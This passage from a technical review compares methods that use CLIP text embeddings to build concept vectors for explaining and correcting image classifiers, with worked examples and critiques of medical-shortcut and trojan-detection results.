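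Moayeri and colleagues then trained a linear layer to predict the class from the 28 cosines, which makes a concept bottleneck without concept labels. It reached 93.8 per cent accuracy, against 94.5 per cent for a linear classifier given the true attributes. This small difference does not show that the cosines match the attributes they are named after, because 28 numbers can separate ten classes without doing so. The average AUROC of 0.8 means that many of them match only loosely.

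The bottleneck misclassified one truck as a ship, and the concept that most favoured "ship" over "truck" was "blue". Moayeri and colleagues interpret this as a spurious link between ships and the blue of sea and sky. This is plausible, but colours had the least reliable vectors, so the vector for "blue" might itself respond to open sky or water.

The same scores can also be used to search a collection of images. Moayeri and colleagues set a separate threshold for each concept, partly because CLIP's text encoder often fails to capture negation. To find skis without snow or people, they searched for images that scored at least four standard deviations above the mean for "skis", at least two below for "snow" and at least one below for "human".

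### From a vector back to words

The map also works in the opposite direction, from a vector in the target model to a word, which is useful when nobody knows which concepts to test. Moayeri and colleagues took the class weight vectors of three ImageNet classifiers, rescaled them to match the variance of ordinary image representations, and mapped them into CLIP's space. They then used ZeroCap, a captioning method that steers the language model GPT-2 with a CLIP embedding, to complete "Image of a" with one word for each vector.

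Crowdworkers then compared each word with a collage of images from the class. On average they judged 94 per cent of the words relevant, and no model fell below 92. "Relevant" included words for other objects common in the images, and only 67 per cent of the words described the main object. All three models yielded "lion" for "lion", but for "water tower" they yielded "large", "tower" and "freeway".

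Moayeri and colleagues suggest that words like "freeway" reveal spurious features of a class. Some of these words may, but the class "front curtain" produced "Pluto" for one model and "world" for another. An odd word can come from the classifier, the map or GPT-2, and we can't tell which from the output.

### Sending the text to the target model

Moayeri's method measures how strongly a concept is present in an image's representation. Kim's sensitivity test also requires a vector along which to nudge that representation, so TextCAVs, by Nicolson and colleagues, maps text into the target model's space.

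They train two linear maps together: F turns CLIP embeddings into target representations, and G does the reverse. The reconstruction loss compares the two models on the same images:

‖F(e(x)) − h(x)‖² + ‖G(h(x)) − e(x)‖²

Text can't enter this loss, because the target model has no representation of a sentence. But F must handle text, and because of the modality gap, text embeddings lie away from the image embeddings on which this loss trains it. Nicolson and colleagues add a cycle loss, which penalises any representation that doesn't return to its starting point after passing through both maps:

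‖F(G(h(x))) − h(x)‖ + ‖G(F(e(x))) − e(x)‖ + ‖G(F(t)) − t‖

The last term introduces the text. It preserves the information in t but doesn't specify where F should map t in the target model's space. F can map t to a direction that the target model never uses, as long as G maps it back.

After training, the concept vector is v = F(t) = Bt + b, where B is F's matrix and b is its offset. This vector generally differs from Aᵀt, because predicting the target model from CLIP is a separate regression from predicting CLIP from the target model. The sensitivity of class k to the concept is ∇zₖ · v, the directional derivative from Kim's method.

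At the penultimate layer, only a linear map remains before the logits, so the gradient for class k is simply that class's weight vector wₖ, and

Sₖ = wₖ · (Bt + b)

This expression does not depend on an image, so once someone has used images to fit the maps, a user can type a description and get its sensitivity for every class directly from the weights. Nicolson and colleagues fed the network an array of zeros to obtain the gradient, but any input would have given the same gradient.

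The formula also limits the harm from the modality gap. The average text embedding, which all descriptions share, contributes the same amount to Sₖ for every concept, so it can change the sign of Sₖ but not how concepts rank for a given class.

For an ImageNet ResNet-50, the top concepts for "albatross" included "gannet", "seagull" and "petrel", and those for "bucket" included "diaper pail" and "watering can". All the concepts relate to their classes, which Nicolson and colleagues take as a sign of reliability. But most are names of similar things, so they give little information about the features the classifier uses to tell an albatross from a gannet.

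### A planted fault in a chest x-ray model

A better test is to plant a fault and see whether the method detects it. Nicolson and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to recognise x-rays with no finding and four conditions, including atelectasis (a collapsed lung or part of one). For a second model, they removed every patient who had atelectasis but no support device, such as a tube or a pacemaker, from the training data, so that every remaining patient with atelectasis had a device. Devices are easy to see on an x-ray, so the model could use them as a shortcut for recognising atelectasis.

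On an ordinary test set, this biased model had an AUROC of 0.68 for atelectasis, compared with 0.73 for the standard model. On a test set with the same bias, it scored 0.81, so testing on data from the same source would not have revealed the fault.

Nicolson and colleagues ranked their 5,000 sentences from clinical reports by sensitivity and labelled the top 50 for each class by hand. The relevance score is the share of those 50 that relate to the class.

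| Top 50 sentences for atelectasis | Standard model | Biased model |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences about support devices | 13 | 44 |
| Relevance score | 0.56 | 0.04 |

The top five for the biased model all described tubes, catheters or other devices. Relevance changed far less for the other classes, falling from 0.90 to 0.80 for fluid in the lungs and staying at 1.00 for fluid around them. This is strong evidence that the ranking depends on the target model, not just on the vision-language model's associations with the word "atelectasis".

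The standard model is harder to interpret. Thirteen of its top 50 sentences for atelectasis were also about devices, and one of its top five for "no finding" reported a fractured sternal wire. Nicolson and colleagues give three possible sources for this noise but don't determine which is responsible: the target model may use unexpected features, the map between the two spaces may be imperfect, or the gradients themselves may be noisy. At the penultimate layer the gradient is a fixed weight vector, so it can't vary from image to image, which makes the first two explanations more likely. A hospital would need to know which of those two is correct, because a model that uses unexpected features has a shortcut that needs fixing, but if the map is at fault, there may be nothing wrong with the model.

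A person can test suspicions one after another. Nicolson and colleagues entered TextCAVs in a competition to find trojans, faults that the organisers had planted in ImageNet classifiers. The method came third, and the team used it to identify all four secret trojans.

### Erasing a concept on the way back

With maps in both directions, one can also edit a representation in CLIP's space and return it to the target model. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) map an image's representation into CLIP's space, erase some concepts there, map it back and run the target model's final layer on the result. They first centre the image and text embeddings to reduce the modality gap.

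An abductive explanation is a set of concepts that preserves the prediction when every other concept in the vocabulary is erased. A contrastive explanation is a set whose erasure changes the prediction. Both sets must be minimal, meaning that no concept can be dropped from them. For one group of ship photographs, keeping "harbour" alone was enough to preserve the prediction.

With 300 concepts, there are 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations. Canizales and colleagues assume that restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from the original class. Under that assumption, one pass through the final layer is enough to check a candidate set, but finding all the minimal sets can still take too long.

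They compare three ways of erasing concepts, one of which is new. It makes the embedding perpendicular to the erased concepts while keeping its dot products with all the others. If e is the embedding, C the matrix of concept vectors, and s the list of desired dot products, with 0 for each erased concept, the edited embedding is

r = e − C(CᵀC)⁺(Cᵀe − s)

where ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse. In the earlier example of "zebra" and "striped", the two concepts have a cosine of 0.8 with each other, and of 0.5 and 0.42 with the image. Erasing "striped" while preserving "zebra" gives r = e + 0.93 × zebra − 1.17 × striped. This edit has length 0.7, although e itself has length 1. Removing "striped" without regard for "zebra" would take an edit of only 0.42. The more similar the concepts in a vocabulary are, the further the edited embedding moves from anything in the images to which the return map was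 fitted.

Canizales and colleagues tested CLIP itself, ResNet-18 and VGG-19 on RIVAL10 and satellite images. They grouped the images by true and predicted class, and in most groups ten or fewer explanations covered every image. Explanations with one or two concepts tended to cover more images than longer ones. However, they had excluded images whose prediction the method changed even when no concept was erased, so those images don't count against the coverage.

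Some common explanations were strange. Those for satellite pictures of annual crops included "fairy" and "coal", and one for ships combined "boat", "wreck" and "sea" with "sausage". CLIP was the classifier in these cases, so no map to another model was needed, and the text vectors, the erasure or CLIP itself must be responsible. The language model Gemini 3 Pro judged a smaller share of explanations plausible for VGG-19 than for any other classifier, and Canizales and colleagues suspect that the linear maps caused this.

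### Changing what goes into the map

An image contains much that is irrelevant to the classifier's prediction. In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) show a photograph that the classifier labels "cat" but for which Text-to-Concept returns "cushions". The cushions are in the picture, but they are a poor explanation of the label. Their method, TEXTER, keeps Moayeri's linear map and changes its input.

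TEXTER first scores each entry of the representation by its contribution to the predicted class. When only a linear layer follows, the contribution is the entry times its weight. TEXTER then takes the six highest-scoring entries and generates a "concept image" that activates them as strongly as possible. The target model processes this image, the linear map converts the result to CLIP's space, and TEXTER returns the closest descriptions from a list. For the cat, it returned "whisker spots".

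This works on the raw entries in a convolutional network such as ResNet-50, which assigned 92 per cent of the concept images to the class it had predicted for the original photograph. For a vision transformer, the figure was only 11 per cent. Yamauchi and colleagues attribute the low figure to entangled features, and replacing the raw entries with those of a sparse autoencoder raised it to 99 per cent. But for a ResNet-50 trained without labels, the autoencoder lowered the figure from 79 to 48 per cent.

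The evidence for the descriptions themselves is weaker. On 100 photographs, with ResNet-50 as the target, TEXTER's descriptions had an average CLIP similarity of 0.227 to the concept images, against 0.207 for Text-to-Concept and 0.205 for descriptions picked at random. But the comparison favors TEXTER, which generated those concept images and chose its descriptions to match them, while Text-to-Concept matched the original photographs. The list of candidates also contains only descriptions written for the predicted class (100 by a language model and 30 by a vision-language model), so an image classified as a cat will tend to get cat-like explanations however the method ranks them.

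In *CE-FAM*, Kuroki and Yamasaki (2025) average each layer's activations over the image, join the averages into one vector and train a small non-linear network to predict CLIP's image embedding from it. The early layers supply colours and edges that the last layer may have lost. To locate a concept in the image, they weight the activation maps by the gradient of the concept's score with respect to those maps.

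Kuroki and Yamasaki compared the highlighted regions with hand-drawn outlines in Broden. A region counts as a hit if its overlap with the outline is more than halfway from a random region's overlap to an ideal region's. With ResNet-50, 14.9 per cent of CE-FAM's first choices were hits, compared with 10.5 and 4.8 per cent for two methods that match each concept to single channels. When they counted the best of four candidate regions, CE-FAM reached 24.7 per cent overall but only 11.4 per cent for colours, where one of the other methods reached 27.0 per cent. Using all the layers instead of only the last added 1.3 points.

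These experiments don't isolate the effect of the non-linearity, which also has drawbacks. A linear map gives each description one concept vector for the whole model, but with a non-linear map the gradient differs from image to image, so there is no single direction to test or correct. The extra network could also compute a concept from features that the target model never combines. Kuroki and Yamasaki list other limits: CLIP tends to respond to whatever is prominent in an image, a very large vocabulary adds noise from irrelevant concepts, and there is no ground truth for how much each concept contributes to a prediction.

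### A map fitted without images

Moayeri and colleagues suggested that one might fit a map with no images at all. A classifier already has a weight vector for each class, and CLIP has an embedding of each class name, so the classes themselves can serve as the paired data. Heyden, Ullah and colleagues (2026), in *CAST*, do almost exactly this, in order to add new classes to a finished classifier. Let the columns of W be the weight vectors of the known classes and the columns of Z the text embeddings of their descriptions. The map from text to weights has a closed form:

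P = WZᵀ(ZZᵀ + λI)⁻¹

For a new class with text embedding t, the weight vector is Pt. Heyden and colleagues expect a linear map to work because, in a thoroughly trained classifier, a class's weight vector points in nearly the same direction as the average representation of its images.

The λ term shrinks the fitted values most in directions of text space where the known classes vary least, since the data give little evidence there. It multiplies the fitted value in each direction by σ²/(σ² + λ), where σ² measures how strongly the known classes vary in that direction. With λ = 1, a direction with σ² = 4 keeps 80 per cent of its value, and one with σ² = 0.25 keeps 20 per cent.

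If a direction is entirely absent from the known classes, σ² is 0 and P maps it to nothing. Heyden and colleagues measure how much of a new description falls into this blind spot:

ρ = ‖(I − ZZ⁺)t‖

It runs from 0, when the known classes' embeddings can be combined to give t exactly, to 1, when t is perpendicular to all of them. It requires only text embeddings to compute. Across four datasets, higher average values were associated with lower accuracy. In one of these datasets, "blue whale" had the highest value of the new animal classes, and its predicted weight vector was the furthest from the one learned from images.

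When only the new classes were options, accuracy was 60 to 80 per cent for most pairings of classifier and CLIP model on the animal dataset, but only 22 to 36 per cent on the 200 bird species. Telling one sparrow from another depends on fine distinctions that the other species' descriptions may not cover. With one CLIP model, CAST reached about 70 per cent on the animals, roughly what two labelled images per class would give. Rewording the descriptions changed accuracy by up to 8 percentage points.

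Heyden and colleagues apply the map to whole classes. The formula would also accept a texture such as "striped", but the resulting vector would depend entirely on how the texture appears in the descriptions of known classes. Calculating ρ first would show whether those descriptions cover the texture at all, though a low value wouldn't guarantee a good vector.

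## Fitting one vector per concept to the scores

An alignment map can predict CLIP's embeddings well on average but still predict poorly along the direction for a single concept, such as "striped". Huang and colleagues' LG-CAV (language-guided CAV) therefore fits a separate vector for each concept to predict that concept's column in the table of concept scores, instead of CLIP's whole embedding.

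### Reproducing CLIP's scores

CLIP and the target model both process the same N probe images. For a description with text embedding t, CLIP gives each image the concept score cos(t, e(x)). Training then adjusts the concept vector v until its concept activations match those scores. The loss is the average squared difference:

L(v) = (1/N) Σₓ [ cos(v, h(x)) − cos(t, e(x)) ]²

Fitting changes only v, while both networks stay frozen. Huang and colleagues use cosines because representation lengths differ a lot between models. They also argue that a graded score carries more information than a yes-or-no label.

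With ordinary least squares on the same images, fitting each concept separately gives the same vectors as Moayeri's map. Any advantage of LG-CAV must therefore come from something else it changes, such as the cosine in the loss, the choice of probe images for each concept, or the weight on each image.

### Moving the scores to the target model's scale

CLIP's scores and the target model's cosines have different ranges. Huang and colleagues plotted both for the concept "skyscraper", with ResNet-18 as the target model, and found two roughly bell-shaped distributions that differed a lot. Their remedy, Gaussian alignment, shifts and stretches CLIP's scores to fit the target model's scale. A score s becomes

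s̃ = μ_T + σ_T (s − μ_C) / σ_C

where μ_C and σ_C are the mean and standard deviation of CLIP's scores for the concept over the probe images. The target model's μ_T and σ_T are harder to obtain, because v does not exist yet. As a stand-in, Huang and colleagues compute the cosine between the target model's representations of every pair of probe images, and take the mean and standard deviation of those.

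Suppose CLIP's scores for "striped" have a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.02, and the target model's cosines have a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.10. An image with a score of 0.24 is two standard deviations above CLIP's mean, so its new score is 0.60 + 2 × 0.10 = 0.80. A score of 0.17 becomes 0.45, and the rescaling doesn't change the order of the images.

The extra spread probably explains much of the benefit. Before alignment, a vector with a cosine of 0.20 with every image would have an average loss of only 0.02² = 0.0004, so learning which images are striped could reduce the loss very little. After alignment, the equivalent vector has a loss of 0.01, 25 times as large.

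Using pairs of images as the stand-in gives every concept vector the same component along the average image. If the average pair has a cosine of 0.60, the mean of the representations, each scaled to length 1, has a length of about √0.60 = 0.77. A vector v whose cosines with the images also average 0.60 must then have a cosine of 0.60/0.77, or about 0.77, with that mean. Two concept vectors that share only this large component would still have a cosine of 0.60. Like the average text embedding in TextCAVs, the component can change the sign of a sensitivity more easily than it can change the ranking of concepts for a class.

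### More wordings, and weights for the images

LG-CAV also averages the text embedding over nearly 30 templates modelled on CLIP's own, such as "a bright photo of the …" and "a cropped photo of the …". Some, such as "the origami …", suit objects better than textures.

The last addition gives more weight to some probe images than to others, and it requires labelled positive images of the concept. For each probe image x, Huang and colleagues compute its cosine with every positive image in the target model's space and take the standard deviation of these cosines, d(x). The image's weight in the loss is

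ω(x) = N exp(−d(x)) / Σₓ′ exp(−d(x′))

The weights average 1, and an image gets more weight if it is about equally similar to all the positives. Huang and colleagues regard such an image as a more stable representation of the concept. But an image with a cosine of 0.1 to every positive also has d(x) = 0, so it gets the highest possible weight without resembling any of them. The weights also can't differ much. For example, an image with d = 0.05 counts only 11 per cent more than one with d = 0.15.

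A user who has only a description of the concept can't compute these weights, but could perhaps do so with generated pictures of it. *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (2026) examines how faithfully synthetic concept images reproduce real ones, both in a network's representation and in the resulting explanations.

### The Broden test

Huang and colleagues tested LG-CAV on 468 concepts from Broden, with nine networks trained on ImageNet as target models. Each concept had ten positive and ten negative labelled images for training, and 1,000 probe images. The simplified dataset has about 38 positive images per concept, which left about 28 for testing, plus negatives. These are the results for ResNet-18, averaged over four runs:

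| Vector | Concept accuracy (%) | Concept-to-class accuracy (average cosine) |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 68.9 | 0.06 |
| Labelled images, adversarial training | 72.6 | 0.10 |
| Text-to-Concept | 70.0 | 0.09 |
| LG-CAV, plain loss | 67.2 | 0.05 |
| + Gaussian alignment | 74.9 | 0.17 |
| + several wordings | 76.4 | 0.19 |
| + reweighting | 77.5 | 0.25 |

For the LG-CAV rows, Huang and colleagues added LG-CAV's loss to the classification loss of the ordinary labelled vector, and they also used the ten positives in the reweighting. The comparison therefore shows that CLIP's scores can add almost nine points to the accuracy achieved with twenty labelled images. It doesn't show how accurate the vector would be with no labelled images, which is the method's intended use.

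Text-to-Concept did slightly better than the vector from twenty labelled images. It normally needs no concept labels, and if Huang and colleagues ran it that way, it is the only label-free method in the table. They describe it as mapping CLIP's features into the target model's space. Moayeri and colleagues had found mapping in this direction less effective than the reverse, so the baseline may be weaker than it needed to be.

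Adding CLIP's scores with the plain loss made the labelled vector worse. Gaussian alignment then raised accuracy by an average of 5.8 points across the nine networks. The full method reached 79.1 per cent on DenseNet-121 but only 70.7 per cent on VGG-13, where adversarial training on labelled images alone reached 68.7 per cent.

Huang and colleagues also varied the weight of the matching loss relative to the classification loss. Quality rose until the weight reached 3 and fell beyond that. It may have fallen because the labels contain information that CLIP's scores lack, but a larger weight also makes each training step larger, which could itself reduce quality.

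A larger CLIP model did not always give better vectors. Replacing the ViT-L/14 model used in the main experiments with the smaller ViT-B/32 raised ResNet-18's concept accuracy from 77.5 to 78.2 per cent. Huang and colleagues suggest that ViT-B/32's larger image patches make it respond more to the overall concept than to local details, which transfer less easily. EVA-CLIP, a later variant with better image-text alignment, reached 79.9 per cent.

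All these figures come from the last layer before the logits. At an earlier layer of ResNet-18, the full method's concept accuracy was 71.0 per cent, and its concept-to-class accuracy, measured as a cosine, was only 0.014. This limits the method's use for TCAV, since only earlier layers can give TCAV scores between 0 and 1.

### Class names as an answer key

Concept-to-class accuracy requires a list of concepts and classes that belong together. Huang and colleagues embed the concept and class names with a language model and list every pair with a similarity above 0.6. The cosine between a random direction and the gradient of a class's logit would average 0, with a typical deviation of about 0.04 in ResNet-18's 512-dimensional last layer, so a cosine of 0.25 is a clear association.

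A higher value may not mean a better explanation, because a classifier need not rely on the concept whose name resembles the class. Nicolson's biased x-ray model relied on support devices, so a faithful vector for "collapsed lung" might rightly have a low value. The threshold also favours concepts that are nearly synonyms of a class. "Striped" and "zebra" may well fall below it, although stripes are the concept one would most want to test on zebras.

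The probe images may account for part of the improvement. Many of them come from ImageNet, and the target model's last layer learned to separate ImageNet's classes. If a concept resembles a class, many of its highest-scoring images will belong to that class, so a vector fitted to them will tend to point towards the class's weight vector. The labelled vector was learned from only twenty Broden images. The test can't separate the benefit of the description from that of 1,000 additional images that suit the target model.

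### Choosing the probe images

Huang and colleagues choose a different set of probe images for each concept. They use CLIP to score a pool of ImageNet images and Broden images of other concepts, then keep the 500 with the highest scores and the 500 with the lowest. Vectors fitted to these images were better on both metrics than vectors fitted to a random selection. If one image in a hundred shows stripes, a random thousand contains about ten striped images, and the scores of the others mostly reflect differences that have little to do with stripes.

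Adding probe images improved the vectors at first, but then the quality levelled off. More images of the same kind can reduce random error in the fit, but they can't correct a mistake that CLIP makes consistently.

Keeping only the extremes risks drawing all the high-scoring images from a single class. ImageNet has about 1,280 training images per class, so the 500 highest-scoring images for "striped" could all be zebras. The fitted vector would then be a vector for zebras, and testing whether the zebra logit depends on it would reveal very little. Limiting the number of images per class would reduce this risk but would require class labels for the pool.

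### Correcting a classifier without concept labels

In a second set of experiments, Huang and colleagues had no labelled positives, so they dropped the classification loss and the reweighting. They took 40 ImageNet classes and used Wikipedia to write a description of each, such as "a cat animal with orange, gold, and red stripes" for the tiger cat.

Huang and colleagues first checked whether the vectors found the right images. For each description, CLIP picked the 50 test images that matched it best, and they counted how many were among the 100 images with the highest concept activation. The average share was 76 per cent for ResNet-18 and between 73 and 86 per cent across the nine networks, compared with about 5 per cent for random vectors. Ten of the 40 descriptions were of dogs, but a vector that merely detected dogs would find only about 20 per cent of the 50 images for its description,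 so the vectors captured finer distinctions.

This comes closer to testing a label-free vector than the Broden experiment does. However, CLIP supplied both the training scores and the answers used in the test. If CLIP scores every orange cat highly for orange stripes, a vector that makes the same mistake will still do well on the test.

Huang and colleagues then used the vectors to retrain the target model's last layer. Within each class, an image's weight in the training loss is proportional to the exponential of its concept activation, so an image with an activation of 0.80 counts 22 per cent more than one with 0.60. They wanted the classifier to learn tiger cats mainly from pictures with clear orange stripes.

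Writing descriptions for all 1,000 ImageNet classes would have taken too long, so they found the class the model most often confused with each one and used the description "a photo of [right class], not [wrong class]". This is an odd choice for CLIP, which gives a word and its negation very similar embeddings, so mentioning the wrong class may pull the description towards it.

Accuracy still improved on all nine networks, by 0.2 to 0.7 points. ResNet-18 went from 69.76 to 70.26 per cent, compared with 69.93 per cent when the same layer was trained to imitate CLIP's class predictions. The improvement is small but larger than the variation between repeated runs, which was about 0.04 points. Its cause is less certain, because Huang and colleagues don't report results for training the layer for the same 20 epochs with equal weights. The procedure needs no concept labels, but it does need a class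 label for every training image.

### Other ways to fit the scores

Later methods fit the same scores with different losses. Kuroki and Yamasaki train their non-linear map mainly to reproduce CLIP's image embeddings, but when the concept vocabulary is known, they can add the squared error on each concept's score. This makes the map more accurate in the directions the vocabulary uses. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) normalises both lists of scores, cubes every entry and maximises the cosine between the results. Normalising removes the difference in scale, and cubing makes the images with extreme scores count most, much as Huang's selection does.

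Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, adapt LG-CAV to models that take images and text and answer in words. They drop every part that needs concept labels and fit each vector by ridge regression:

minimise ‖Hw − s‖² + λ‖w‖²

Each row of H is the target model's representation of one probe image, and s lists CLIP's scores for the concept. The concept vector is w scaled to length 1. Multiplying all the scores by a constant only changes the length of w, so a difference in spread between the two models no longer affects the concept vector.

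The representation has thousands of entries, but there are only hundreds of probe images, so without the λ term, many vectors could reproduce the scores equally well. The λ term makes the solution unique, and that solution is a weighted sum of the probe images' representations. If none of the images shows stripes, the vector for "striped" has to be built from representations of images without stripes.

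The regression has a closed-form solution, so large vocabularies add little computing time. On 328 photographs of skin, testing 20,000 words took only eight seconds longer than testing 500. Either test took about 60 to 90 seconds on one graphics card.

Janizek and colleagues tested the method on simple drawings. They trained copies of OpenFlamingo-4B, an open multimodal model, to label the drawings "positive" or "negative", and controlled how strongly features such as "red" or "square" were associated with each label. They compared the model's sensitivity along each concept vector with the feature's real effect, which they measured on a balanced set of drawings. Across eight pairs of features, the correlation was 0.53. It exceeded 0.6 for six pairs, but the method failed for left/right and top/bottom.

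For two of the six successful pairs, the expected words did not work, so Janizek and colleagues chose replacements from the highest-ranked words. They used "bars" and "cube" for drawings of striped and solid rectangles, where the expected words had no significant effect, and replaced "empty" and "filled" with "loops" and "spots". The correlations for these pairs therefore overstate how well the method would work for a user, who wouldn't know the right answer in advance.

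When the probe images resembled the training images, correlating CLIP's scores with the model's answers worked slightly better than fitting vectors, but the vectors were useful when the two sets differed. In another experiment, one feature was associated with "negative" in the training images but with "positive" in the probe images. The sensitivity had the correct sign for this feature in 92 per cent of 60 cases, compared with 18 per cent for the correlation, which doesn't use the model's internal representation.

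This is independent evidence for the general approach, but it doesn't replicate the Broden test. The experiment uses different target models, images and loss, and it measures whether a concept affects the answer, not whether the vector correctly identifies images of that concept.

On the skin photographs, the concepts that raised the predicted chance of cancer included "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae" (bleeding under the skin). The images that matched them best mostly showed blue or purple ink, which dermatologists use to mark a spot for biopsy. When Janizek and colleagues added purple dots to generated pictures of healthy skin, the prediction changed as their ranking suggested. The vectors therefore captured a feature the model used, but the matching words from CLIP's vocabulary described it incorrectly. Similarly, "hair" corresponded to pictures of scalps, and on chest x-rays "wiring" corresponded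 to pacemaker leads and other medical devices. Janizek and colleagues therefore treat the ranked words as hypotheses that a person has to check against the images and then test by altering the images.

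## The vector that detects a concept and the vector along which it varies

Text-to-Concept, TextCAVs and LG-CAV can produce different vectors from the same description and probe images. More images wouldn't make the vectors agree, because they represent different things. A vector can be a filter, which holds the weights that best predict the concept from the entries of the representation, or a pattern, which holds the amounts by which those entries change as the concept gets stronger.

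The terms "filter" and "pattern" come from brain imaging. The experiments that compare them used labelled examples, so applying the distinction to vectors made from text is an inference from the methods' loss functions.

### Three vectors from the same images

For each probe image, let f be the target model's representation minus its average over all the probe images, and let g be CLIP's embedding minus its average. The covariance matrices S_ff, S_gg and S_fg are the averages of ffᵀ, ggᵀ and fgᵀ over the probe images. The concept score minus its average is g · t.

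Text-to-Concept fits the matrix A that best predicts g from f. The least-squares solution is A = S_fgᵀ S_ff⁻¹, so the concept vector is

Aᵀt = S_ff⁻¹ S_fg t

To fit a single concept instead, one regresses the score g · t on f. Least squares gives S_ff⁻¹ times the average of f(g · t). That average is S_fg t, so the two fits agree.

TextCAVs fits a matrix B that predicts f from g. Leaving aside its offset and its cycle loss, the vector is

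Bt = S_fg S_gg⁻¹ t

One can also skip the fitting and take the covariance between each entry of f and the concept score, which is simply

S_fg t

Aᵀt is a filter, while S_fg t and Bt are patterns. S_fg t is proportional to the change in the target model's representation that accompanies a higher score. Bt is the change we would predict in that representation if CLIP's image embedding moved by t.

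Whole-space and single-concept fitting can easily give different vectors. LG-CAV's cosine loss is enough to make them differ, and so is its use of different probe images for each concept, which changes S_ff and S_fg. Janizek and colleagues use ridge regression, which replaces S_ff⁻¹ with (S_ff + λI)⁻¹. The vectors still match if both fits use the same λ, but not if each concept gets its own. As λ grows, λI outweighs S_ff and the vector turns towards S_fg t, so a heavily regularised filter is partly a pattern.

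### A distractor in two channels

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) explains the difference with two measurement channels. The first picks up a brain signal mixed with the heartbeat, and the second picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the brain signal, so the best classifier gives both channels equally large weights, even though the second contains none of that signal. A surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

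The same arithmetic applies to an image classifier. Let s and n be the amounts of stripes and grass in an image, independent and each with variance 1. Suppose the layer has two entries, f₁ = s + n and f₂ = n, and CLIP's score for "striped" equals s. The pattern is the covariance of the entries with the score, (1, 0). The rows of S_ff are (2, 1) and (1, 1), and those of its inverse are (1, −1) and (−1, 2), so the filter is (1, −1). The pattern and the filter are 45 degrees apart.

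Now take a class, say "meadow", whose logit is f₂. It depends only on grass, and its gradient is (0, 1). Its sensitivity to "striped" is 0 with the pattern and −1 with the filter. The filter gives −1 because a step along (1, −1) lowers f₂, which means less grass. This is the correct derivative along the filter, but it doesn't measure the effect of stripes on the meadow logit.

Averaging over runs won't reveal the mistake. Every image has the same gradient, so the TCAV score is 0 on every run, which would count as a strong negative effect under Kim's significance test. Wenkmann and Garreau prove that the vector converges as the number of random images grows, but a filter converges to the filter's direction rather than the direction along which the concept varies.

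A useless channel can even get the larger weight. In a second example by Haufe and colleagues, two groups of measurements differ by 3 in the first channel and not at all in the second, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. The best linear classifier has weights (1, 2). To turn these weights, the filter, into a pattern, they multiply them by the covariance matrix of the data. Here the rows of the noise covariance are (1.02, −0.30) and (−0.30, 0.15), and the product is (0.42, 0), so the pattern does not include the second channel.

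*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) calls such a channel a suppressor and shows that the pattern gives it no importance. Two common ways of measuring importance, flipping pixels and shuffling a feature's values, can give it some. That is reasonable for finding what the classifier uses, since it does use the channel, but misleading for finding where the signal is.

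For a single filter, the multiplication gives the covariance between the data and the filter's output, as *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) explains. The pattern therefore depends on the filter only through its predictions, which *A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction* (2023) describes as a drawback. Two filters with very different weights have the same pattern if they make the same predictions.

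A text-based filter is easy to convert into a pattern. Multiplying Text-to-Concept's vector by S_ff cancels the inverse and leaves S_fg t. For an LG-CAV vector, the covariance between f and the vector's own concept activations gives the pattern for whatever the vector detects, including any mistakes it learned from CLIP.

### When concepts occur together

The example assumed that stripes and grass are independent. If they are not, as may be the case in photographs, the two kinds of pattern differ. Suppose CLIP's embedding has one entry for s and one for n, and the description "striped" points exactly along the first. The table gives each vector and, after the colon, the sensitivity of "meadow".

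| Vector | s and n independent | s and n correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Target to CLIP, S_ff⁻¹ S_fg t | (1, −1): −1 | (1, −1): −1 |
| CLIP to target, S_fg S_gg⁻¹ t | (1, 0): 0 | (1, 0): 0 |
| Covariance, S_fg t | (1, 0): 0 | (1.5, 0.5): 0.5 |

When striped images tend to contain more grass, the covariance vector for stripes includes a grass component. A class that depends only on grass then seems to depend on stripes too. The map from CLIP avoids this because CLIP has a separate entry for grass, and a regression on both entries can hold grass constant while stripes vary.

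This favours the direction that TextCAVs uses for sensitivity tests, but the example assumes that t is the direction in which image embeddings move when stripes are added, and the modality gap is one reason to doubt that. S_gg⁻¹ also magnifies any part of t that lies in directions where CLIP's image embeddings hardly vary, and the estimate there may be mostly noise. The covariance vector needs no inverse, so it is more stable, but it also picks up whatever accompanies the concept in the probe images.

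### Tests against a known direction

To measure which vector is closer to the true direction, we have to know that direction. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) created cases where it is known. They added a timestamp to 1 per cent of the melanoma pictures in a set of skin photographs, brightened 20 per cent of the hand x-rays in one age group, and generated ten classes of synthetic birds, each class defined by a single body part. The true direction is the difference between a network's representations of the same image with and without the concept.

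The Pattern-CAV estimator is the covariance between the representation and the concept label, divided by the label's variance. For yes-or-no labels, this is the difference between the mean representations of examples with and without the concept. On all three datasets and at all 13 convolutional layers of the VGG16 classifier, Pattern-CAV was closer to the true direction than the normal vector of a support vector machine (SVM) was. The SVM was better at telling images with the concept from images without it.

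A difference of means had an advantage in this test because the true directions are also differences between representations. But a difference between representations is also the direction one wants for a sensitivity test.

Filters also have a problem with scale. Multiplying an entry of the representation by 10 multiplies the pattern's corresponding entry by 10, but it divides the corresponding entry of an unpenalised logistic-regression filter by 10, because a smaller weight on the larger input gives the same output. Rescaling the entries before fitting brought the filters closer to the true direction, but Pattern-CAV was still closer.

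On the synthetic birds, each class has to depend on its defining part, so Pahde and colleagues measured how far the TCAV score was from the neutral 0.5. Pattern-CAV reached the maximum distance of 0.5 on VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, and the filters scored lower. This measure can't detect a wrong sign, because a score of 0 is as far from 0.5 as a score of 1. In the meadow example, the filter would have reached the maximum distance even though the effect doesn't exist.

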